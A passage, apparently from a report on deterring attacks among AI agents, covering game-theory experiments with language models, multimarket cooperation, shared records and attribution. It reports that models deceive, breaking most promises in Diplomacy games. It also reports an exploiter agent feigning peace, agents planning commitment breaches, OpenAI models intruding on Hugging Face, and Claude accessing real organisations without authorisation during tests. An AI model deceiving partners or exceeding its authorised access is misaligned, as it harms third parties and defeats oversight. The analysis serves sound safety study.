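Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third player, announcing that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting the agents post public messages. Each of four models played 20 games per condition against copies of itself, for 320 games in all. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war, meaning at least one agent attacked.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All |
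|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 95 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 65 |
| Three players | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 | 81.3 |
| Known end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public messages | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 42.5 |

**Unknown length.** Restraint can be worthwhile when more rounds may follow. Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first section, and suppose that after each peaceful period there is an even chance of another. Lasting peace is then worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 6, while attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5 and ends the game. This is again a stag hunt. An agent should wait if it thinks the chance of an immediate attack is below one half and expects an opponent that waits now to keep waiting.

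Both war and peace are therefore equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. In the experiment, 51 of the 52 wars in this condition began in the first period, and the other 28 games stayed peaceful to the end. GPT-5 explained one attack by writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet wrote that it was waiting to "test if we can establish a mutually beneficial pattern".

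With more opponents, it is more likely that at least one will attack. If an agent puts the chance of an attack by each opponent at 30%, it should wait when it faces one opponent. In a three-player game it faces two, and the chance that at least one attacks is 51%, so it should attack. GPT-5's stated reason was that "if any would attack, attacking avoids my worst".

Wars would have become more common even without such reasoning, because three agents have more chances to start one than two. If each model's agents had attacked independently and as readily as before, the overall war rate would have risen from 65% to about 71%. The actual rate was 81.3%, so the agents also became more aggressive. Sonnet, which had never attacked in the two-player game, accounts for most of the difference.

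Every condition had a limit of ten periods, and only the agents' knowledge of it differed. When agents know the limit, backward induction, the reasoning behind the chain-store paradox, predicts war in the first period. Sixty of the 80 games in this condition ended in the first period, and only one lasted until the tenth. Gemini wrote "I will use backward induction" and reasoned back from period ten.

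Here the agents understood the game well, but they faced a commitment problem, which better understanding does not solve. With the payoffs above, two agents that attack at once get 1 each, while ten periods of peace would give each 30.

**Public messages.** The messages were what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning that they did not directly affect payoffs and agents did not have to do what they said. They can still help when there are two equilibria, because an agent that would rather wait has a reason to say so and to believe an opponent that says the same. GPT-5 agents proposed a rule that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it one period ahead. With messages, 27 of the 34 wars had a single attacker, compared with 25 of 52 without them.

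The content of the messages probably didn't reduce the number of wars. According to Chupilkin's description, agents couldn't read each other's messages until the period after they were sent, and 33 of the 34 wars began in the first period. Nearly all of the reduction in wars therefore came before any agent had read a message. Agents may have attacked less because they expected to be able to talk, or because a prompt that mentions messages sounds more cooperative. After the first period, peace almost always lasted with or without messages, so reading them could have prevented few wars.

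### How many steps ahead do models reason?

Deterrence requires an attacker to think at least one step ahead, to the defender's response. Often the attacker must think further ahead, because the defender's response depends on what the defender expects the attacker to do next. Economists measure this depth of reasoning with "level-k" models. A level-0 player doesn't think about others, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on.

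Most games reveal a player's depth of reasoning poorly, because players at different levels may choose the same action. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore introduces four games in which nearly every level up to 10 has its own action. In one, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player also gets a bonus of 24 for naming exactly two less than the opponent, or 8 for naming exactly one less. A level-0 player names 70, a level-1 player names 68 and a level-2 player names 66, so a player that names 60 has reasoned to level 5.

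When told how deeply their opponent reasoned, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped reasoning one step short. Zhang and Sarkar note that people in earlier experiments of this kind reached a depth of about four at most.

The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even with the least noisy moves, their accuracy stayed above 80% only in the number game. It was 55–66% in a five-player game, 10–18% in an auction, and below 3% in a bargaining game. Agents in real conflicts usually have to make this inference too, because nobody tells them how their opponent thinks. In the simplest case, where the opponent did not reason about them at all, the models often acted as if it did, even when they had described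 it correctly.

*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 agents in groups of 50 learn about one another from experience. Each agent decided whether to join a project that became more valuable as more agents joined. The right decision depended on the current price of joining, not on the order of past prices. When prices rose steadily, seeing three earlier rounds halved the group's error, from about 11 participants to 5.6. When prices jumped up and down in a narrowing range, the error fell only from 18.7 to 14.2.

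Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were extending trends more than reasoning about one another, but their results vary more than this conclusion suggests. In another sequence, labelled "diverging", which had weaker dependence between the agents, experience reduced the error from 17.2 to 3.3. If agents do rely on trends, they will be poor at anticipating an opponent that suddenly changes its behaviour, as an attacker may.

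Older and smaller models seem to lack even the reasoning that led to war in Chupilkin's games with a known end. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied the Qwen 2.5 family in a game where four players contribute to a shared pot. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But when the prompt named the final round, it nearly always kept contributing as before, although it could no longer gain by doing so. Teo notes that more capable models do defect in the last round. A method of keeping the peace that works on a weak model may therefore fail on a stronger one that takes the final round into account.

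### From trusting aggressors to exploiting restraint

In 2023, the main worry was that language models were too trusting. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) adapted the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers compete for territory. In the adapted version, a player's yearly score is the number of supply centres it holds minus the number of military units it has. Everyone gains by disarming, but a disarmed player is easy to invade.

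The best models of the time, including GPT-4, mostly disarmed and scored well when they played against copies of themselves. The researchers then added an exploiter that acted peacefully until the others had largely disarmed, switched to a program trained for conquest, and finally disarmed to collect its points. A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The models kept disarming beside aggressive neighbours, failed to organise a joint response, and attributed peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had begun attacking. They mistook a game that rewarded aggression for one in which goodwill was enough. This peace would have been stable only if an aggressor could expect the others to punish it.

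More recent models are harder to fool. Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar by comparing them. As that scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62% in one task, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Recent models also deceive more capably. The models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support an ally or join an attack.

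In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each action had a value on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

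GPT-5.2 tended to expect its opponents to show more restraint than they did. It was also restrained in its own play, and lost all four games it played without a deadline against the other two models. Its opponents had understood it correctly and saw that they could escalate safely. The models of 2023 failed to punish aggressors partly because they did not recognise them, whereas GPT-5.2 often described the danger accurately and still held back. However, when Claude went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", although Claude's reasoning presented it as a deliberate strategy.

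In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Its opponents were slow to detect the change. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but then forecast only another threat, and GPT-5.2's next action destroyed Gemini. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Either way, an opponent's past behaviour was a poor guide to its next action once its incentives had changed.

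Some misreadings were unavoidable because the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. The opponent saw an attack and could not know it was an accident. Even an agent that reasons perfectly can mistake an accident for a deliberate attack, unless the other side can credibly explain what happened.

### What can recorded reasoning show?

Much of this evidence is text in which models explain their choices. Chupilkin cautions that this text was produced under experimental instructions, so it may not show what caused the choices. The order of the prompt is another reason for caution. It asks for the action first, then the message, then the reasoning, so a model that follows it writes its explanation after its choice, unless it has already reasoned in hidden text.

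The counts of different kinds of reasoning also need careful interpretation, because they heavily overrepresent cooperative agents. In the two-player game of unknown length, Chupilkin classed 51% of entries as cooperative and 28% as precautionary, although most games ended in war. Agents wrote one entry per period, so a game that stayed peaceful produced ten times as many entries as one that ended in the first period.

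Zhang and Sarkar checked whether models' actions matched their stated beliefs. When the models knew their opponent's level, their actions closely matched those beliefs at almost every depth. Stated beliefs are therefore useful for predicting what a model will do, but the match doesn't prove that they caused the action. Zhang and Sarkar cite earlier studies in which models relied on features of a question that their explanations never mentioned. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents that broke their commitments had usually written down their plan to do so beforehand, which would help a monitor that could read these plans.

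A model's correct account of backward induction or the prisoner's dilemma may also come from memory, because textbooks often explain both. Forecasts are better evidence of understanding, because researchers can compare them with what the opponent then did. For example, Gemini's reasoning identified the right danger, but its failed forecast did not account for it. Another good test is to change one feature of a game and see whether behaviour changes as it should. By that standard, Chupilkin's models did respond to a known end, whether or not their explanations show understanding.

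### The same game in different words

Language models often play the same game differently when it is described differently, which an agent that understood the game would not do. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with identical payoffs, and presented the same strategic persona in different formats. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version of the persona and 23.0% of the time with a more descriptive one.

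The largest difference between formats was about 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek v3.2. Describing the game in different terms had less effect, up to 19 points for GPT-5.2, and changing how the prompt presented past rounds moved its cooperation by only 6 points. Interaction also magnified the differences in three of the four models. When GPT-5.2 played against fixed strategies, changing from the plain to the descriptive persona shifted its cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 when it played a copy of itself. A small shift in one agent's behaviour changes how the other responds, which in turn affects the first agent.

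*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025) compared English and Vietnamese versions of the same games and found that the language of the prompt sometimes affected play as much as the choice of model did.

Chupilkin's checks compared different models but not different prompt wordings. Rewording a prompt can produce much larger changes than the 22.5-point fall with public messages. The effect of a known end to the game is harder to dismiss, because Sonnet went from no wars to war in every game, and the other three models also went to war every time. The exact rates in all these experiments, including Anthropic's 98%, are specific to the models and prompts tested. A developer who finds that a threat deters GPT-5.2 would have to repeat the test with other descriptions of the model's role, including ones that an attacker's operator might write.

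## How does sharing information across domains strengthen deterrence?

An agent that meets its counterpart only once in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting, even if it recognises the dilemma. If the two keep meeting, each can make its future cooperation depend on how the other behaves now. Agents may also meet in several domains, which are separate settings with their own actions and payoffs, such as a shared server and a market. An agent that attacks in one domain can then lose out in the others if the agents there hear about it.

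### How patient must an agent be?

Suppose the two agents on a shared server from the first section play round after round, with payoffs of R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Both follow a trigger strategy, cooperating until someone defects and then punishing. In the harshest version, grim trigger, the punishment is to defect forever.

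An agent that defects gains T − R = 2 in the current round. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 3, so it loses R − P = 2 each time. With a discount factor of δ, one unit in every later round is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + ... = δ/(1 − δ) today. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

On the server, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. If the discount factor δ is 0.6, all later rounds together count 1.5 times as much as the current one, so a defector gains 2 and loses 3. If δ is 0.4, they count two thirds as much as the current one, so the defector gains 2 and loses 1.33. A δ of 0.6 may describe an impatient agent, or one that thinks there is a 60% chance of another round.

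The threat is credible because an agent whose counterpart will always defect does best by defecting too. *Lecture 15* (Ozdaglar, 2010) uses this to show that grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Grim trigger stops working if both agents know which round is the last, for the same reason that the chain store could not deter its competitors.

The folk theorem extends this result to other games and other patterns of play. If players are patient enough and their interactions have no known end, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

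The theorem shows which outcomes are possible but doesn't determine which one will occur. Constant defection remains an equilibrium, and repetition can make outcomes worse. In one of Ozdaglar's examples, the only equilibrium of the game played once gives each player 2. When the game is repeated, patient players can get stuck at 1 each, because anyone who switches to the better action triggers a round in which both get −1.

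Some of the punishments the theorem relies on are also not credible. In another of Ozdaglar's examples, a player would have to accept a payoff of −100 in every round to punish its partner. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham avoid this problem with a narrower version of the theorem in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*. In this version, patient players can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to some equilibrium of the game played once, because returning to that equilibrium is a credible punishment.

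### Linking two domains

Suppose the same two agents also exchange data in a market. Each round, an agent can send the data it promised or send junk. R and P are 3 and 1 as before, but T is 6.5, so cheating is more tempting. (S, the payoff from being cheated, is −1. It doesn't affect the threshold, because a cheater never receives it.)

Cooperation in the market requires a discount factor of at least 3.5/5.5 = 0.636. If the agents' discount factor is 0.6, an agent that cheats in the market gains 3.5 and loses 3, so the agents cooperate on the server but not in the market.

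Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, analysed this kind of situation for firms that compete in several markets at once. In the case of the two agents, each responds to cheating in either domain by defecting in both. An agent that expects punishment in both domains may as well cheat in both, so the expected loss from punishment has to outweigh the combined gain from cheating.

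| | Gain from cheating | Later loss at δ = 0.6 | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server alone | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Market alone | 3.5 | 3 | 0.636 |
| Both, linked | 5.5 | 6 | 0.579 |

The agents can now cooperate in both domains. The threatened loss exceeds the gain by 1 on the server and falls short of it by 0.5 in the market, so when the domains are linked, the surplus on the server covers the shortfall in the market.

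Linking the domains works only if the surplus is large enough. If T in the market were 7.5, an agent that cheated in both domains would gain 6.5 and lose 6. Agents that insisted on linking would then lose their cooperation on the server as well, so they would do better to keep the domains separate.

### Why identical domains add nothing

Suppose the agents trade in two identical markets instead. An agent that cheats in both gains 7 and loses 6. With ten such markets, it gains 35 and loses 30. Each extra market adds the same temptation and the same punishment, so the threshold stays at 0.636. Two identical servers don't need linking, because the agents already cooperate on each. In this basic model, linking helps only if the domains differ and at least one has more punishment than it needs to sustain cooperation.

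This result depends on payoffs adding up across domains. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* considers firms that value each extra unit of profit less than the one before, for example because of taxes or managers' incentives. Linking markets then always makes cooperation easier, and may sustain it in every market even if it would fail in each one alone.

Suppose two identical domains have T = 6, R = 3, P = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, so that all later rounds together count as much as the current one. An agent values each round at the square root of its total payoff. If the domains are separate, cheating in one raises the total from 6 to 9 for one round and then lowers it to 4. The agent gains 0.55 and loses 0.45, so it cheats. If the domains are linked, cheating in both raises the total to 12 and then lowers it to 2. The agent gains 1.01 and loses 1.04, so it cooperates, because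 cheating in the second domain adds less to the gain than cheating in the first but more to the loss.

### What do the agents have to share?

When the same two agents meet in both domains, each already knows what the other did. But an agent often has one counterpart on the server and another in the market, and those counterparts can link the domains only by sharing information.

Other agents need to know who did what to whom. The victim's identity matters because punishment can look just like cheating. If A cheats B and B responds by sending A junk, a record that shows only "B sent junk" will lead others to punish B, and agents that expect this will stop punishing anyone.

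Each agent also needs the same identity in every domain, so that the agents on the server can recognise a trader who cheated in the market. Because agents are easy to replace, this identity should belong to the operator or to something else that lasts.

Sharing information can deter cheating even when the news often fails to arrive. Suppose news of cheating in the market reaches the server before the next round with probability m, and otherwise never does. An agent that cheats only in the market gains 3.5. It loses 3 in the market and an average of 3m on the server, so it holds back if m is at least one sixth. Cheating in both domains doesn't benefit the agent either, because the victim in each domain can punish it without news from the other.

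Delay is a bigger problem. An agent that knows the news is coming can cheat on the server just before it arrives. Cheating in this way leaves the agent 0.1 worse off than cooperating if the news is one round late, but 0.14 better off if it is two rounds late. Software agents can complete many rounds in the time it takes a person to file a report, so the records probably have to update automatically.

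### Do players learn to link their games?

An equilibrium is of little use if agents never find it. In *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (2020), Donahue, Hauser and colleagues simulated populations of 50 players in which each pair played two repeated games at once. A player could give up 1 unit of payoff to give their partner 5 units in one game, but only 3 in the other. Players tended to copy strategies that earned more and occasionally tried a new one at random.

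When players could react only to what happened in the same game, they cooperated 74.1% of the time in the high-benefit game and 37.5% in the low-benefit one. When they could also react to the other game, cooperation rose to 87.2% and 64.4%. Most of the cooperative players had learned a strategy called Linked Tit-for-Tat, in which a player becomes less likely to cooperate in both games if a partner defects in either.

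Linking games also changes how forgiving a player can be while still sustaining cooperation. In separate games, it can forgive a defection at most 80% of the time in the high-benefit game and 67% in the low-benefit game. In linked games, only the weighted average of the two rates is limited. For example, a player can forgive every defection in the low-benefit game, as long as at least 20% of the time it responds by withholding cooperation in the high-benefit game.

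This flexibility helps even when the games are identical. Linking them creates no new equilibrium outcomes, but many more strategies lead to full cooperation, so players are more likely to come across one. Cooperation also lasts longer once established. In separate games, it took about 1,000 random new strategies before one displaced a fully cooperative equilibrium strategy, compared with more than 18,000 in linked games.

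Linking domains was less useful in coordination games such as the stag hunt, where players can cooperate without any threat of punishment. Donahue and colleagues found that it could slightly reduce cooperation in these games. An agent that mistakes a coordination problem for a hostile one could therefore do harm by spreading the dispute to other domains.

People did not behave as the simulations predicted. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) tested 316 students in Britain. Students who played only a high-benefit game cooperated 78.6% of the time. Those who also played a low-benefit game with the same partner cooperated in the high-benefit game 60.5% of the time, about as often as those who had a different partner in each game (62.4%).

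The students with a single partner linked their games. They cooperated in the high-benefit game 90.5% of the time when the partner had just cooperated in both games, but 64.8% of the time when the partner had defected in the low-benefit one. Linking the games made them stricter without making their partners more cooperative. The gap in cooperation was already there in the first round, before anyone had a defection to punish, so playing two games at once may itself have made people less cooperative.

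Software agents may not share this difficulty, but they could have a related one. In simulations by Rossetti and colleagues, linking games helped much less when players adjusted their strategy in one game without considering the effect on the other. An operator could easily create this problem by running a separate instance of an agent in each domain, with no shared memory.

Sharing information can also spread cooperation without punishment. In *Information sharing promotes prosocial behaviour*, Szolnoki and Perc (2013) simulated players on two grids who imitated their neighbours. Players were slower to change strategy if their counterparts on the other grid used the same one. With a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation, this let cooperators take over both grids at a temptation (the payoff for defecting against a cooperator) of 1.16, compared with 0.95 without sharing. However, the effect depends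 on cooperators clustering together. In *Emergent route towards cooperation in interacting games*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2021) linked games differently and found no benefit when anyone could meet anyone, as agents in an open market often can.

### What if each agent sees something different?

The analysis so far assumes that agents observe one another's actions perfectly. In practice, a missing file could result from an attack or a fault, and two agents may see different evidence. *Lecture 8* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows how these problems can undermine punishment when observation errors are independent, neither agent randomises and each strictly prefers its own plan.

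Suppose A and B both plan to cooperate, and A then sees what looks like a defection by B. A knows B's plan, so it concludes that its observation was probably an error and ignores it. B can foresee this, so it can defect without being punished, and the plan to cooperate fails. This happens even if errors are very rare.

Sharing information can help agents avoid this problem. If both agents see the same record, they can agree to punish whenever it shows a defection, even if they suspect an error. Some economists therefore study games in which players observe privately but report publicly. A shared log can help agents coordinate their response even if at least one of them already knew every fact in it.

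Without such a log, several domains can still provide better evidence than one. *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) studies two players who meet in several identical markets and receive a separate, noisy reading of each other's actions in each. If each reading is right 80% of the time, a cooperator is misread as defecting in any one market 20% of the time, but in three particular markets at once only 0.8% of the time.

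The strategy splits the markets into two groups. Players punish by defecting in the first group while still cooperating in the second. Readings from the second group can trigger punishment by themselves only if all of them are bad, which makes false alarms rarer.

The benefit was small and depended on the conditions. With two markets, the strategy never did better than treating each market separately. With six markets and a discount factor of 0.7, it raised payoffs by 0.87% to 4.75%, but only when readings were right 64% to 83% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, separate treatment mostly did better. Pooling evidence across domains is therefore an exception to the rule that identical domains add nothing, but it helps far less than linking the server to the market.

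### Who will warn the others?

An attacker that meets a new victim every round has nothing to fear from any one of them. Its victims can deter it only by warning the agents it will meet next. Suppose a share w of agents read warnings and defect against anyone named in one. An attacker that cheats everyone gets T in the first round. After that, it gets P from those who read warnings and T from the rest. Cheating doesn't pay if

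w × δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Deterrence depends on the discount factor multiplied by the share of agents that act on warnings. With the server's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.6, at least five sixths of agents must act on warnings to deter an attack.

A group can deter attackers without identifying them. Wolitzky describes "contagion" strategies for groups whose members meet at random and cannot recognise one another. Each member cooperates until it meets a defector, then defects against everyone from then on. Defection eventually spreads back to the original attacker, so patient members avoid starting it. But a single mistaken defection eventually ends cooperation for everyone, and members who always defect are a problem for any strategy in an anonymous group. Large groups, such as the users of online marketplaces, therefore rely on identities and records, which let them punish only the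 attacker.

Warnings take effort, and most of the benefit goes to others. A victim that has already stopped dealing with an attacker gains nothing by reporting it, unless it expects warnings in return. If sending a report lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, two agents that can exchange reports face a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2 and P = 0. Each will keep sending reports if its discount factor is at least one third and the other would stop as soon as it received none.

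Ntemos, Pikramenos and Kalouptsidis (2021) study a richer version in *Dynamic Information Sharing and Punishment Strategies*. Two agents track something that keeps changing, such as the state of a network. In every round, each agent gets a noisy observation and decides whether to send it to the other. Sending it lowers the sender's payoff by a fixed amount. The value of an observation is how much it reduces the other agent's uncertainty, so it depends on what that agent already knows.

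If the agents know when their dealings will end, neither shares anything. If the dealings go on indefinitely, the agents can sustain sharing with a form of grim trigger that punishes withholding, but only for some states of belief. For example, when an agent is already nearly certain, one more observation may not be worth sending. The model has only two agents, and they can withhold observations but not falsify them.

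A victim may also have a reason to cheat others instead of warning them. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) study communities that shun cheaters. They find that if the shunning is permanent, no relationship can sustain more cooperation than its two partners could achieve on their own.

Suppose an agent deals with A on the server and with B in the market, and cooperates with B only because cheating would also lose it A's cooperation. If A cheats the agent and the community shuns A forever, the agent has only B's cooperation left to lose. With the earlier numbers, cheating B then gains 3.5 and loses 3, so the agent would rather cheat B than report A and keep cooperating with B. If A can eventually return, the agent still has A's future cooperation to lose. Ali and Miller show that forgiveness can make cooperation stronger than it would be between two partners alone.

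Reports can also be false. A seller could accuse a rival of fraud to take its customers, and anyone can make an accusation without evidence, whether or not it is true. Suppose 1% of dealings involve an attack, victims report 90% of attacks, and 2% of honest dealings lead to a false report. Then only about 31% of reports are true. Communities can ask for evidence, such as signed records, or require a deposit that the reporter forfeits if the report proves false. Both requirements also burden honest reporters, so more attacks may go unreported.

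### Errors, private data and collusion

When domains are linked, a mistake in one can end cooperation in all of them. Suppose each domain has a 1% chance per round that an agent wrongly sees a defection and triggers permanent punishment. In separate domains, cooperation lasts 100 rounds on average. It lasts about 50 rounds if two domains are linked and about 10 if ten are linked. Doubt about who carried out an attack, which the next section covers, adds to this risk.

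Errors also weaken the deterrent, because an agent that may be punished anyway has less reason to cooperate. If f is the chance per round that an error ends cooperation, the condition for a trigger strategy becomes

δ × (1 − f) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With a discount factor of 0.6, the server alone can tolerate an f of up to 16.7%, but the linked server and market only 3.5%, because linking has used up most of the surplus.

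One remedy is to link the domains no more than necessary. If errors are very rare, extending punishment from the market to the server one time in five is enough, since the threshold was one sixth. Four out of five errors in the market then leave the server unaffected. Another remedy is to forgive by periodically returning to cooperation, as in Glenn Ellison's version of the contagion strategies, which Wolitzky describes. This version can withstand rare errors in a group of fixed size, but the result does not cover groups that grow while the error rate stays the same.

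A record of who did what to whom also exposes private data. Competitors could use it to learn who trades with whom, and attackers could use it to learn which attacks worked. A common identity across domains makes this worse because it links activities that an operator may have had good reasons to keep separate.

Agents can reduce the exposure by sharing less. To punish a market cheat, the agents on the server need its identity and confirmation that it cheated, not the contents of the trade. A third party could hold the full records and disclose only whether an agent has a confirmed violation. Ntemos and colleagues cite earlier work on competing firms that share security information through such a body. The agents then have to trust the third party, and anyone who breaks into it gets all the records. Accusations are also harder for the agents to check when they can't see the details.

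Bernheim and Whinston studied collusion between firms, where the same arithmetic applies. Sellers can "cooperate" by keeping prices high and "cheat" by cutting them. Linking markets then makes price cuts easier to deter, at the buyers' expense.

US airlines seem to behave this way. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* reports that airlines that meet on few routes do not coordinate their fares, while those that meet on many coordinate almost perfectly. Airlines whose routes overlap more also charge more similar prices and change them less. Additional contact matters only when existing contact is low or moderate, so a few shared markets may be enough to increase coordination. These estimates depend on a model of how airlines compete, because collusion could not be observed directly.

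Sharing records of attacks may not help sellers collude, because a register of unpaid deliveries and deleted files doesn't show who has cut prices. But whoever runs the register decides what counts as an attack, and a group of sellers could use it to exclude a competitor for charging less, so buyers and regulators have good reason to want a say in its rules.

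## Can an attack be deterred when the attacker may not be identified?

Shared records of attacks deter attackers only if they name the right agent. Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, is especially hard with AI agents because an operator can copy, rename or delete an agent, and an agent can attack through someone else's machines.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company did not know who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. The models had launched the main attack from an endpoint that a customer of another company,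 Modal, had left unsecured. Hugging Face later had to clarify that nobody had broken into Modal itself (Fortune, 2026).

Horne (2026) reports in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, but an operator that had planned an attack would have had good reason to keep quiet.

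### Three kinds of error

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, distinguish three mistakes a defender can make, all of which have happened in cyber incidents. In a detection failure, the defender misses an attack. Iran blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers while the Stuxnet malware was damaging its nuclear centrifuges. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998, US investigators attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In a false alarm, the defender believes there was an attack when there was none. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported a suspected Russian intrusion that turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

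All three errors weaken deterrence. Missed attacks make punishment less likely, and mistaken punishment gives agents less reason not to attack. If an agent faces a 60% chance of punishment after attacking and a 20% chance after behaving well, only the difference of 40 percentage points deters it.

### Hiding behind a more aggressive rival

The model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets the chance to attack. That attacker knows what it would gain, and it loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the servers involved and the style of the code.

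The defender gets y for retaliating against the guilty agent and y − 1 for retaliating against an innocent one, where y is between 0 and 1. It retaliates against an agent if the probability that the agent is guilty exceeds 1 − y, so if y is 0.25, it has to be more than 75% sure. Unlike the defender in the attack game, this defender is always willing to retaliate when it knows who attacked.

The defender works out the probability of guilt with Bayes' rule:

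P(A attacked, given the signal) = P(A attacked) × P(signal, if A attacked) / P(signal).

Suppose A and B are equally likely to get the chance to attack. An alarm sounds after every attack and at no other time, but it does not show who attacked. If each would attack with probability 0.1 when given the chance, the probability that B is guilty after an alarm is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. If A's probability of attacking rises to 0.3, the probability that B is guilty falls to 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.25.

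The same thing happens when the defender has some evidence. In the last column below, the evidence points to B, and such evidence points to the real attacker 80% of the time.

| Probability that A / B would attack | Suspicion of B, no evidence | Suspicion of B, evidence points to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.3 / 0.1 | 25% | 57% |
| 0.3 / 0.3 | 50% | 80% |

A defender that must be 75% sure before it retaliates would retaliate against B at first, but not once A becomes more aggressive. B then has less to fear, although neither B nor the evidence has changed. If B then attacks more often, some of the suspicion shifts from A back to B, so A has less to fear too. One agent's aggression therefore makes all of them more aggressive, even if they have no dealings with one another.

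This process does not escalate without limit, because suspicion depends on how often the agents attack relative to one another. In the last row, both attack three times as often as they did at first, but B is just as suspect as it was then. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always has exactly one equilibrium.

A defender that concentrates on its most aggressive rival makes a mistake. If it assumed that every attack came from that rival, its other rivals could attack without any risk.

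### Which improvements in detection help?

Better evidence makes retaliation more accurate if attackers don't change their behavior. But attackers who know what the defender can detect will adjust, and some improvements in evidence then lead to more attacks.

| Change | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never more |
| Detecting more attacks, always with the right culprit | Never more |
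| Detecting more attacks, with identification as accurate as before | Never more |
| No longer detecting attacks whose culprit is too unclear to punish | Never more |
| Detecting more attacks that are easy to confuse with someone else's | Sometimes more |
| Getting conclusive evidence for some attacks that already led to retaliation | Sometimes more |

False alarms protect attackers because any alarm might be false. Suppose that one of two agents, A and B, always has the chance to attack, and that each would take it with probability 0.1. If the alarm also sounds in 5% of cases without an attack, nearly a third of alarms are false, and the probability after an alarm that each agent was the attacker falls from 50% to 34%. Detecting more attacks also makes a larger share of alarms real, so it has the same effect as reducing false alarms if identification stays as accurate.

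A defender could gain by detecting fewer attacks. If it never punishes A after a certain alarm, using that alarm to detect A's attacks does not deter A. It only makes the defender less sure that B is responsible when B sets off the same alarm.

**Detecting attacks that look like someone else's.** Suppose it is equally likely that A can attack, that B can, or that neither can. The defender must be more than 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. It has two alarms, which never sound without an attack.

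| | No alarm | Alarm 1 | Alarm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks, old system | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A attacks, new system | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B attacks, either system | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under the old system, the threat of retaliation deters both agents only when they have little to gain, so A attacks at 80% of its opportunities and B at 50%. The defender is 76% sure that A is guilty after alarm 1 and certain that B is guilty after alarm 2, and it retaliates in both cases.

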